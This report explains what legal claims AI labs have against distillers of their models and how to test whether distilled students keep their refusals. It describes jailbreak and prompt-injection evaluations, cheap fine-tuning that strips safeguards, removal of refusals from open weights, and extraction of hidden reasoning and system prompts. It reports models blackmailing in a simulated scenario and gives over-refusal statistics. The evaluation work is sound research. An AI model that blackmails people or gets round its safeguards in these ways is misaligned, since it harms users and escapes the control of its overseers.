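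Developers don't always forbid the use of their models' outputs to train other models. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using outputs to improve other language models. Meta lifted that ban with Llama 3.1 and asked instead that the resulting model's name begin with "Llama".

### Whom the promise binds

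A contract binds only those who agree to it. The Shenzhen company is bound even though its staff signed up under false names, because they accepted the terms on its behalf. But the false names make the agreement harder to prove, since the lab has to connect the accounts with the company.

Many distillers never open an account with the developer whose model they copy. Anthropic says that Chinese labs generally reach Claude through proxy services, which open accounts and resell access, and that some, like SenseTime, buy saved transcripts. The reseller breaches Anthropic's terms, but its customer may never have agreed to them. Henderson and Lemley write that such terms don't "run with" the output, so a competitor can train on answers that somebody else has posted online.

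The lab might still sue the buyer for interfering with the reseller's contract. In *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005), Altera sold programmable chips and licensed customers to use its programming software only for those chips. Clear Logic asked the customers for the files the software produced and used them to make competing chips. Clear Logic had never accepted the licence itself, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld Altera's claim that Clear Logic had induced customers to break their licences.

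A distiller that orders transcripts from a reseller is in much the same position as Clear Logic, but a developer that downloads a public dataset isn't, especially if it doesn't know where the answers came from. Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. If Anthropic could prove that, it could ask a court to treat the shell company's promise as MiniMax's, though American courts don't readily ignore the legal separation between companies.

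### When copyright law displaces the contract

Contract law in the United States is state law, and section 301 of the federal Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. The section can apply even to material that copyright does not protect. Otherwise a state could restore the control over listings that telephone companies lost in *Feist*.

In *ML Genius v. Google*, the lyrics website Genius accused Google of copying its song transcriptions. Genius had planted a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in them that spelled "red handed" in Morse code, and the pattern turned up in Google's search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it relied on its terms of service, which forbade commercial copying. The Second Circuit in New York held in 2022 that the Copyright Act displaced this contract claim because it was in substance a copyright claim, and the Supreme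 Court declined to hear the case. An AI lab that found its watermark in a rival's model could lose a contract claim in New York for the same reason.

The Seventh Circuit had taken the opposite view in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD put listings from more than 3,000 telephone directories on a CD-ROM and licensed the cheaper version for non-commercial use only. Zeidenberg bought it and sold access to the listings online. Nobody owned the listings, but the court enforced the licence because a contract restricts only the people who accept it, whereas copyright restricts everyone.

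The most helpful decision for a Californian lab is *Altera*, where the Ninth Circuit held that the Copyright Act didn't displace Altera's claim because its licence restricted how customers used the software's output, rather than merely forbidding them to copy it. A ban on building competing models also restricts use. OpenAI's separate ban on automatically extracting outputs looks much more like a ban on copying, so the Act is more likely to displace it.

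*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) is the main threat to that argument. Bright Data collected public posts from the social network X and sold them. X's users own their posts, and X has only a licence to use them. Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, dismissed X's claims about the scraping and sale of the posts. He reasoned that X was trying to set up a private copyright system over other people's material that conflicted with the one Congress had created. He later let X pursue claims that the scraping had strained its servers.

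AI labs have likewise given customers whatever rights the labs had in the outputs. But Bright Data sold copies of posts that were already public, while a distiller obtains new answers under a contract and needn't sell copies of them. A lab could also argue that the Copyright Act doesn't cover text without a human author, and so doesn't displace a contract about it. The distiller would reply that Congress left such text free for anyone to use. No court appears to have decided this question.

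Henderson and Lemley conclude that many of the labs' restrictions should be unenforceable, partly because they create something close to copyright where none should exist. *Altera* is a good counterargument in California, but it is more than twenty years old, and Altera did own the copyright in its software. *Contractual Override* (2025) adds, in their favor, that the Copyright Act makes a copyright owner's exclusive rights subject to exceptions such as fair use, and that a contract can prohibit uses those exceptions allow.

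Anthropic contracts with customers in Europe through an Irish subsidiary under Irish law, so the American rule in section 301 wouldn't protect a distiller in Munich that had opened its own account.

### What a broken promise is worth

Even a lab that wins may recover very little, because its own contract may limit damages. For both sides, Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits and cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the Shenzhen company had accepted similar terms and paid an average of two cents an answer, its five million answers would have cost $100,000, and the lab could recover no more than that for the breach.

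California doesn't let companies limit their liability for deliberate wrongs such as fraud. But the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that they can limit it for a breach of contract that isn't also a separate legal wrong. A lab whose contract includes such a limit would therefore want to add a fraud claim based on the false names.

OpenAI has protected itself better. The May 2025 version of its agreement for business customers allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions on use, and removes the cap on liability for wilful misconduct.

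Under either contract, the lab must still prove its loss. Some customers of a cheap student model would never have paid for the teacher, so the lab loses nothing on those sales. For the other sales, the lab would again have to show how much of the student's success came from the teacher.

An injunction, a court order to stop doing something, avoids the need to calculate damages. OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to arbitration but keep the right to ask a court for an injunction. A judge could readily order a company to stop using false accounts. Ordering it to stop selling a finished model would be a much bigger step, because the model may also contain years of the company's own work.

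### Whether the clauses restrain competition

The clauses bar customers from competing with their supplier, and a court could refuse to enforce them for that reason alone. California voids contracts that restrain anyone from carrying on a lawful business, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that for agreements between companies, judges must weigh the restraint's harm to competition against its benefits.

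A lab would argue that its clause leaves rivals free to build models from their own or licensed data, and that the lab would have to restrict access if anyone could copy its work so cheaply. This defence is reasonable for a company with many strong competitors, but weaker if all the leading labs impose the same ban, because a developer then can't simply switch to another supplier.

Henderson and Lemley object that the restrictions limit competition and discourage honest research. They also see "a certain hypocrisy" in labs that call training on the public's data fair use and then try to prevent others from doing the same (quoted in SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson’s “The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions”*, 2025). But they admit that without these terms, developers have fewer ways to prevent harmful misuse. They would rather have legislators decide which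 uses to forbid. Newman and Sawicki's *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026) also looks to legislation, and discusses penalties for companies that accumulate unenforceable terms. An unenforceable clause can still deter a university or start-up that can't afford a lawsuit, but a company that uses false names ignores it.

Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, made a similar complaint from the Chinese side, calling the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In the same article, a Chinese expert accuses Anthropic of using litigation to keep its monopoly, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have filed any lawsuits.

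### What a distiller could steal

In American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't easily discover it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) explains that model weights comfortably qualify. But a black-box distiller receives only the model's answers, which the lab sells to anyone with an account, and Anthropic's terms classify outputs as the customer's confidential information. The law also permits reverse engineering, or buying a product and studying it to learn how it works.

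*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) gives labs their best argument. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million life insurance quotes in four days from a website Compulife had opened to the public. The Eleventh Circuit held that even though anyone could look up a single quote, using a bot to take more than any person could collect might be improper. In 2024 it upheld a finding that the defendants had misappropriated Compulife's trade secret.

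Tishler thinks a court could easily apply that reasoning to distillation. Sokhansanj disagrees, because Compulife's secret was a proprietary database. Sokhansanj has the better argument for ordinary answers. Someone who collects enough quotes has copied much of Compulife's database, but even five million answers don't reproduce a model's weights. The answers may help a student acquire some of the teacher's abilities, but the lab can't easily call an ability secret when it demonstrates that ability to every customer.

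A distiller may also seek information that the lab doesn't show to customers. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued its rival Pathway Medical in Massachusetts in February 2025. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway's co-founder had logged in with someone else's medical credentials and tried to make the system reveal its hidden instructions. Sokhansanj mentions a recent suit over similar conduct, probably this one, that settled before a court reached the merits. Observers had considered the suit's trade secret claim highly questionable.

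Labs have a stronger claim when distillers extract hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the analysis would change if distillers could obtain full non-public reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. In September, Anthropic reported that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu had extracted reasoning traces from Claude, mostly between May and July. If Anthropic's account is right, Sokhansanj's conclusion no longer holds for those campaigns.

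Anthropic withholds its models' full reasoning from customers, which helps show that it took reasonable steps to keep the reasoning secret. Getting around those steps looks more like improper means than like studying a product. The distillers could still question whether they received the withheld reasoning or a fresh account of it, and whether the reasoning for a single coding problem has any value as a secret. A court following *Compulife* would probably consider the whole collection rather than each trace.

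A successful trade secret claim could also apply to the student model itself. Under the European Union's 2016 trade secrets directive, courts can stop the sale of goods that significantly benefit from an unlawfully acquired secret, if the seller knew or should have known how the secret was acquired. Japan has a similar rule for products made with a stolen technical secret. A lab would have to persuade the court that a model sold as an online service counts as such a product.

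### When a false account becomes computer crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main American law against hacking. It punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have, and it lets victims sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. This broke police rules, but the Supreme Court held that it didn't break the act, because he was entitled to use that database. The court's test was whether a person was allowed into the system, regardless of their purpose.

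A customer who trains a rival model on answers from an ordinary account has broken the contract but hasn't accessed any part of the lab's systems that was closed to them. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring computer access charges merely because someone had violated a website's terms of service.

*hiQ v. LinkedIn* helps distillers less than they might hope. hiQ collected data from public LinkedIn profiles and continued after LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit found that this probably didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because anyone could view those pages. But a frontier model's API is open only to customers with an account and a key. hiQ's contractors had also used fake accounts to view pages that required a login. Later that year the trial judge held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ then settled, accepting a $500,000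 judgment and liability under the act, including for the fake accounts. A settlement doesn't bind other courts, so this one gives only weak support to a lab suing a distiller.

A distiller that continues after being banned is more likely to break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act than one that only violates the terms of use. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company logged in to Facebook through users' accounts with their permission. The Ninth Circuit held that violating Facebook's terms wasn't enough to break the act, but that the company broke it by continuing after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network addresses. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. If Alibaba knew that Anthropic had shut it out, the move would be much better evidence of unauthorized access than false names alone.

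A lab should therefore write to the company by name. If the lab only closes an account opened under a false name, the company behind the account can say it was never told to stay away.

The lab's case is stronger still if the distiller used stolen credentials. Sokhansanj explains that in *United States v. Cuomo*, the Second Circuit upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. Anthropic says that proxy services often use stolen API keys belonging to real companies. A distiller that knowingly used such keys would be in a similar position to the defendants in *Cuomo*. The lab's case is harder if the distiller opened an account under an invented name, because the lab did grant access to that account. The lab could reply that the account holder lied to get round its ban on customers in China.

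The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is better at stopping access than at compensating a lab for a rival product. To sue, a company normally has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The cost of investigating the distiller's accounts can count toward that amount, but the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* read the act as concerned with technological harm, so profits lost to a cheaper competitor probably don't.

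### The old rule against taking a rival's news

During the First World War, the International News Service copied Associated Press war reports from bulletins and early newspaper editions, then sold them to papers farther west. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Associated Press* (1918) that this was unfair competition, even though nobody could own the news. It objected that INS was trying to reap where it had not sown, and labs make a similar complaint about distillers.

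But the decision rested on a kind of federal judge-made law that the Supreme Court abandoned in 1938. Some states kept the rule, and the Second Circuit then narrowed it in *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), a case about pagers that displayed live basketball scores. The court held that the Copyright Act displaces most such claims. A claim survives when a direct competitor takes time-sensitive information that costs money to gather, does not pay for it, and so threatens the original business's incentive to gather it. The NBA lost, partly because Motorola's side paid its own people to follow the games and report the scores.

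A lab could probably show cost, free-riding and direct competition. It would struggle to show that the answers were time-sensitive, since a worked solution to a programming problem can be just as useful for training a student model next month as it is today.

### The claim against the Shenzhen company

As of early December 2026, no lab appears to have sued anyone over distillation. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had violated its terms of service, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026), but its September report lists no lawsuit among its countermeasures. The difficulty of suing in China doesn't fully explain this, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have sued xAI either, despite Musk's testimony. Labs may also not want a defendant's lawyers to examine how they trained their own models.

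The contract case closest to distillation concerns human-made data. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a suit by Fastcase, a legal publisher, against Alexi, which had licensed Fastcase's collection of court decisions. Fastcase alleges that Alexi used the collection to train and run a competing AI research product. Alexi reportedly denied any breach before the suit. Fastcase knows who signed its licence, but a model developer may not know who distilled its model.

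The Californian lab can make a similar claim, because the Shenzhen company opened the accounts itself. The arbitration clause would help the lab, because Chinese courts enforce American judgments much less reliably than foreign arbitration awards. Courts enforce those awards under the New York Convention, a treaty that China, Germany, Japan and the United States have all joined. The company might deny that it agreed to arbitrate, but proof that its staff opened the accounts and accepted the terms would also rebut that. If the company still refused to pay, the lab could try to collect from money that customers in Munich and Osaka owed the company.

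American trade secret law can also reach abroad. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), the Seventh Circuit allowed Motorola to recover for worldwide sales by Hytera, a Shenzhen radio maker that had used Motorola's stolen source code, because Hytera had marketed the radios at American trade shows. But Hytera's engineers had taken the code itself. The competitor in the invented case has only ordinary answers, so the lab would probably lose a trade secret claim against it.

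If the lab names the company in a ban and the company opens new accounts, the lab also has a good computer access claim and should be able to get an American court order against further access. That order would be hard to enforce in Shenzhen, but the lab can keep closing the accounts it finds. *Altera* gives the lab a reasonable chance of winning contract damages, though the lab's own terms may limit them to a small sum. The lab probably can't use any of these claims to take the finished student model off the market in Germany or Japan.

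## How to test whether a student kept its safeguards, and what tests of released models show

If a competitor sells access to its student model, a tester can buy access and measure which requests the model refuses. Finding out whether distillation changed those refusals requires more models than published tests usually include.

### The models and the prompts

A test of whether a student kept its safeguards needs to compare the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it, using the same prompts and settings for all three. The difference between the two versions of the student shows what changed during training, and the teacher's results show how often the student could have learned to refuse.

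Testers usually take harmful prompts from public collections. HarmBench covers hundreds of harmful behaviours in seven categories, including cybercrime and chemical weapons, according to SecurityWeek. SORRY-Bench spreads its requests evenly over 44 topics, so a model can't score well by refusing only the most common kinds. JailbreakBench matches 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same themes.

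The harmless prompts matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. A good harmless prompt, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, shares words or a subject with a harmful request. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses a language model to check that each harmless prompt is innocent and answerable. The prompts need to be answerable because a model may also decline a question when it doesn't know the answer.

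Anyone can repeat a test that uses a public set of prompts, but a developer can also train a model to refuse those particular ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses private prompts for its safeguard tests.

The prompts should also be in the languages customers use. CAISI found in late 2025 that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. CAISI was testing for censorship, but a student could likewise refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in German.

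### Judging the answers

The crudest way to judge answers is to search them for refusal phrases. *Style Over Substance* (2026) describes a judge that counts a reply as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and as unsafe otherwise. This judge would pass a reply that apologises and then gives harmful instructions, and fail a rambling but harmless reply that contains no such phrase.

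Counting refusals by matching responses against a list of phrases works especially poorly for distilled models, because a student tends to pick up its teacher's phrasing. If the student used to apologise when refusing but now declines in the teacher's words, which aren't on the list, its refusal rate would appear to fall sharply even if it still refused every request.

It is better to judge the content of the reply. The main instructions in *Style Over Substance* have a language model judge separately whether the reply avoids the request and whether it contains usable steps, methods or code. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* counts a reply as harmful only if it gives actionable help, so a warning or "I don't know" doesn't count. The refusal rate and the attack success rate (the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer) therefore needn't add up to 100%.

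Language models also make mistakes when they judge answers. *Style Over Substance* shows that the wording around an answer can reverse a judge's verdict even when the harmful content stays the same. In an example from *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a reply repeated harmful material with no warning or correction, and one of two specialised judge models still labelled it safe. A careful tester would have people check a sample of the verdicts without knowing which model wrote each answer.

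### Over-refusal and dangerous ability

Over-refusal needs its own test, and the choice of prompts affects the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measured refusals on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Kimi K2.6 refused 2.6% of them and Kimi K3 refused 2.4%. Some of the prompts may really be harmful, so these figures slightly overestimate over-refusal, but they show roughly how often an ordinary user would meet a refusal. A model will usually refuse more often when tested on harmless prompts that look harmful.

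Testers also have to measure what a model can do. A student that gives no useful answer about a nerve agent may have refused, or it may have tried and failed. The difference matters in distillation because the distiller is trying to raise the student's ability and may be weakening its refusals at the same time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability directly, and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), trailed the best closed models by four to seven months.

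### Whether the filters were on

A tester who sends prompts to a commercial service is usually testing the model and its separate filters together. This is useful for learning what a customer could get from the service, but not for learning which refusals a student could have picked up from the model itself. The tester should therefore say whether the teacher's filters were on, and ideally test the teacher with and without them, although outsiders usually can't turn them off.

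*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) illustrates how much the way a model is served can affect test results. The audit used XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. When another company hosted K3's official weights without a filter, the model refused 86.5% of the harmful prompts and 4% of the harmless ones. Through Moonshot's own service, the figures were 98% and 70%. Most of the harmless prompts sent through that service got empty answers, which Agarwal attributes to Moonshot's filter.

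The exact figures may be unreliable, because the audit is one person's work and its appendix gives refusal figures that don't match these. K3's reasoning was also on in Moonshot's service and off in the other setup, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. Still, the 70% is a very misleading measure of K3's own behaviour.

### An invented test with 500 prompts

The following numbers are invented. A tester sends 500 harmful prompts to the Californian lab's model, with its filters off, and to the Shenzhen company's student before and after distillation. If a model refuses a share $\hat p$ of $n$ prompts, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

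$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

| Model | Refusals | Refusal rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 480 of 500 | 96% | 94.3% to 97.7% |
| Student before distillation | 350 of 500 | 70% | 66.0% to 74.0% |
| Student after distillation | 250 of 500 | 50% | 45.6% to 54.4% |

The student's refusal rate fell by 20 percentage points. To get an interval for that change, the tester should use the fact that both versions of the student received the same prompts. Say the student refused 120 prompts only before distillation and 20 only after it. With $b=120$ and $c=20$, the change and its standard error are

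$$\Delta = \frac{c-b}{n} = -0.20, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.022$$

The interval for the fall runs from 15.7 to 24.3 points, so chance in the selection of prompts can't plausibly explain the result.

If the tester never had access to the student before distillation, they can only compare the teacher at 96% with the finished student at 50%, a gap of 46 points. Attributing the whole gap to distillation would more than double its real effect, because 26 of those points were there before distillation began.

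The mistake can reverse the conclusion. If the student had refused only 200 prompts before distillation, its refusal rate would have risen from 40% to 50%, an improvement. The teacher and the finished student would have the same scores as before, so the gap between them would still be 46 points.

The refusal rate also doesn't measure how often the student gives usable harmful help. Suppose that the student gave such help on 60 of the 150 harmful prompts it didn't refuse before distillation, and on 175 of the 250 it didn't refuse afterwards. The attack success rate across all 500 harmful prompts nearly triples, from 12% to 35%, because the student refuses less and is also better at answering. If the student also went from refusing 60 of 500 harmless look-alikes to refusing 10, some of the lost refusals on harmful prompts came from a general drop in caution, which customers with harmless questions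 would welcome.

These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Another training run on the same data might produce a somewhat different student. The 20 points also include any loss of refusals that further training on other text would have caused.

### DeepSeek's models

At the end of January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of DeepSeek's R1, as Fortune (2025) reported. They used an automatic method to turn 50 HarmBench prompts into jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. R1 gave harmful answers to all 50. OpenAI's o1 did so for 26% of the prompts, according to SecurityWeek, and the other models ranged from 36% to 96%.

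The confidence interval formula above doesn't work at 100%, where it gives an interval of zero width. An exact method gives 93% to 100% for 50 successes out of 50. R1 was therefore clearly weaker than o1, but the test couldn't distinguish R1 from the model that scored 96%.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning, having the model evaluate its own reasoning, and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". This is plausible, but the explanation covers several methods, and the test didn't compare R1 with an earlier version.

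In a broader evaluation in September 2025, CAISI reported that the updated R1 from May 2025 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This R1 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task.

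CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights instead of using the company's own service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains. The American models it tested included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose weights aren't public, so filters outside the models may account for some of the 86-point gap, though it would be surprising if they accounted for most of it.

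Newer DeepSeek models seem to do better, though the tests differ. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, reports ability and cost but no refusal results. Agarwal ran that model on StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful a model's answers are to a fixed set of adversarial prompts, and lower scores are safer. On this test, the two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.032) and Kimi K3 (0.048), were at least as safe as the American models, GPT-4o (0.053) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.203).

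But Agarwal also put models in a simulated scenario where they could use blackmail. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 98% of runs, GPT-4o in 13%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests can still behave badly without being asked to.

### GLM, Kimi and Qwen

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the kind of prompt. CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it 10 tasks that required it to develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, while working as an agent. It refused none of them in up to 300 messages per task.

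With only ten tasks, zero refusals is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 31%, but the contrast is still large. CAISI attributes the lack of refusals to safeguards that don't fully prevent GLM-5.2 from helping with hacking when the request isn't openly malicious. A security researcher and a criminal may want the same exploit, so a model that refused all such work would be much less useful for defence.

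On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. Filters matter a good deal here, because CAISI tested the American models with their outside filters on, as the public gets them, and the Chinese weights with no added filters, as someone hosting them privately would run them. This fairly compares what a user could get, but it doesn't isolate the refusals in the weights. CAISI turned the American models' filters off for its tests of ability.

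The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together that month, mainly for hacking ability. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. In a simulated company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The American models again had their outside filters off, so the results compare the models' abilities but don't show whether a customer could get the same help from an American service.

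*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, compares the accused labs' models more directly by testing them on the same agent tasks.

| Measure | Number of tasks | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully refused a direct malicious request | 194 | 71.6% | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| Gave no actionable help with it | 194 | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% |
| Fully refused when the attack was hidden in material the agent read | 40 | 22.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
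| Refused a harmless task | 57 | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |

On direct requests, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 differed by only four refusals, which means very little. DeepSeek-V4-Flash refused 25 fewer requests than GLM-5.2, which is probably a real difference. All three sometimes gave no actionable help even when they didn't fully refuse, so counting only refusals would make them look more dangerous than they were.

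The evidence on Qwen is weaker. *Who Judges the Judges?* put risky questions in Chinese to several models and looked at the answers that counted as safe. For Qwen3.5-397B, about 70% of the safe answers on violence and terrorism, and on illegal activities, contained refusal phrases. MiniMax-M2.5 also refused often, while DeepSeek-V3.2 was more likely to answer safely without refusing. These shares leave out unsafe answers, so they don't measure how often each model gave harmful help. They also don't measure over-refusal, because the questions were risky.

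### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material

Developers publish less about refusals than about ability. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results from safeguard benchmarks for GLM-5.2. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, less capable of hacking, so that preventing misuse would depend less on refusals. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on further training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during that training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks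 in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect with recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had to take control of the program within three attempts. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

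So the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. But Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), and the company says the best closed models are still ahead. Anyone can now get the weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

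The removal does have one advantage over refusals, which someone who downloads the weights can suppress fairly easily. Restoring a missing ability takes suitable data and more training. At 81%, however, little of the ability is missing.

### Why these tests don't show what distillation did

All the comparisons between Chinese and American models above have the same problem as the 46-point gap in the invented test. They compare finished models from different companies, with no baseline from the student before distillation. The pretrained models that some labs publish can't serve as that baseline, because they haven't had any safety training.

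How often a model refuses also depends on how much safety training its own lab did. A lab could distil heavily and then spend months teaching its model to refuse, or distil nothing and skip the safety training. Anthropic says that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5 on harvested Claude transcripts, and Qwen 3.5 readily refuses risky questions. Those refusals might have come from Claude, but Alibaba could equally have added them itself. DeepSeek's R1 refused almost nothing under attack, but that could be because DeepSeek did little safety training, or because its reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and gave no weight to refusals.

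It is similarly hard to tell why a model performs poorly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor hacking results, but K3 may instead have had too little reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro, which uses the same base model, scored far higher on Moonshot's test three months later, after more of that training.

Anyone can retrain open weights, which also complicates testing. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact and says the results are only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it, because there are known ways to remove refusals from open weights. If a criminal's copy of Kimi helps with an attack, the criminal may have removed its refusals, regardless of what Moonshot distilled. A copy from an unfamiliar host may also have had its refusals removed without the tester's knowledge.

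The accused labs could find out whether distillation weakened the safeguards in their own models. Moonshot has already trained K3.1 Pro with and without security data and published the difference. It could run the same comparison with and without a teacher's answers, and count refusals as well as exploits. None of the accused labs appears to have published such a comparison, so the best available evidence comes from researchers who distil smaller models themselves and keep a copy of the student from before distillation.

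## What training on ordinary answers does to refusals

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer when our models are distilled by an unauthorized lab". The company cited its own distillation research to support its warning about dangerous abilities, but published no test of a student model's refusals alongside it. Other researchers have tested smaller students and found more mixed results than Anthropic's statement suggests.

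"Loss of safety training" could describe three different outcomes for refusals. A student may never learn the teacher's refusals, it may lose refusals it had before distillation, or it may gain the teacher's abilities, including some that could do harm, without the refusals that go with them. Training can produce all three at once, but the evidence for each is different.

### When the data contain no refusals

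Suppose the Shenzhen competitor asked mostly coding questions, and the Californian lab's model refused one in a thousand of the five million prompts. The competitor would have 5,000 refusals. These would not help the student model learn to code, and a short script could delete most of them by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that".

A student model can learn to refuse if nobody removes the refusals from its training data. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and the original LLaMA models, which had no safety training, on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Students trained on more of this data produced less toxic text on a standard test, because they learned to decline much as ChatGPT does.

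Knowledge carried over far less well. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 17% of a set of factual questions correctly before this training and 10% afterwards, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. But when ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA models trained on the most data also used one 81% of the time, up from 13%. So refusals spread more like style than like knowledge. The models are now very old, but this is direct evidence that refusals can pass from one model to another through text alone.

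*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that student models became less safe even after training on a teacher's refusals.

### How harmless training weakens existing refusals

Many distillers start from a model that already refuses some requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that such a model can lose its refusals without anyone intending it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then tested them on 330 harmful instructions. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it follow nearly any harmful instruction. Both models also became less safe, though to a lesser extent, after training on ordinary datasets of instructions and helpful answers.

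Cao, Lyu and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table covers seven of the models, each trained three times on each dataset with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights.

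| Dataset | Content | Versions with weakened refusals | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | Coding instructions | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 3 of 21 | Little change, except in one model |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | Little change |

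Training on Alpaca is a form of black-box distillation, because an OpenAI model wrote its answers. Training on Dolly, whose answers were written by people, weakened refusals about as much, so the kind of task seems to matter more than whether a machine wrote the text.

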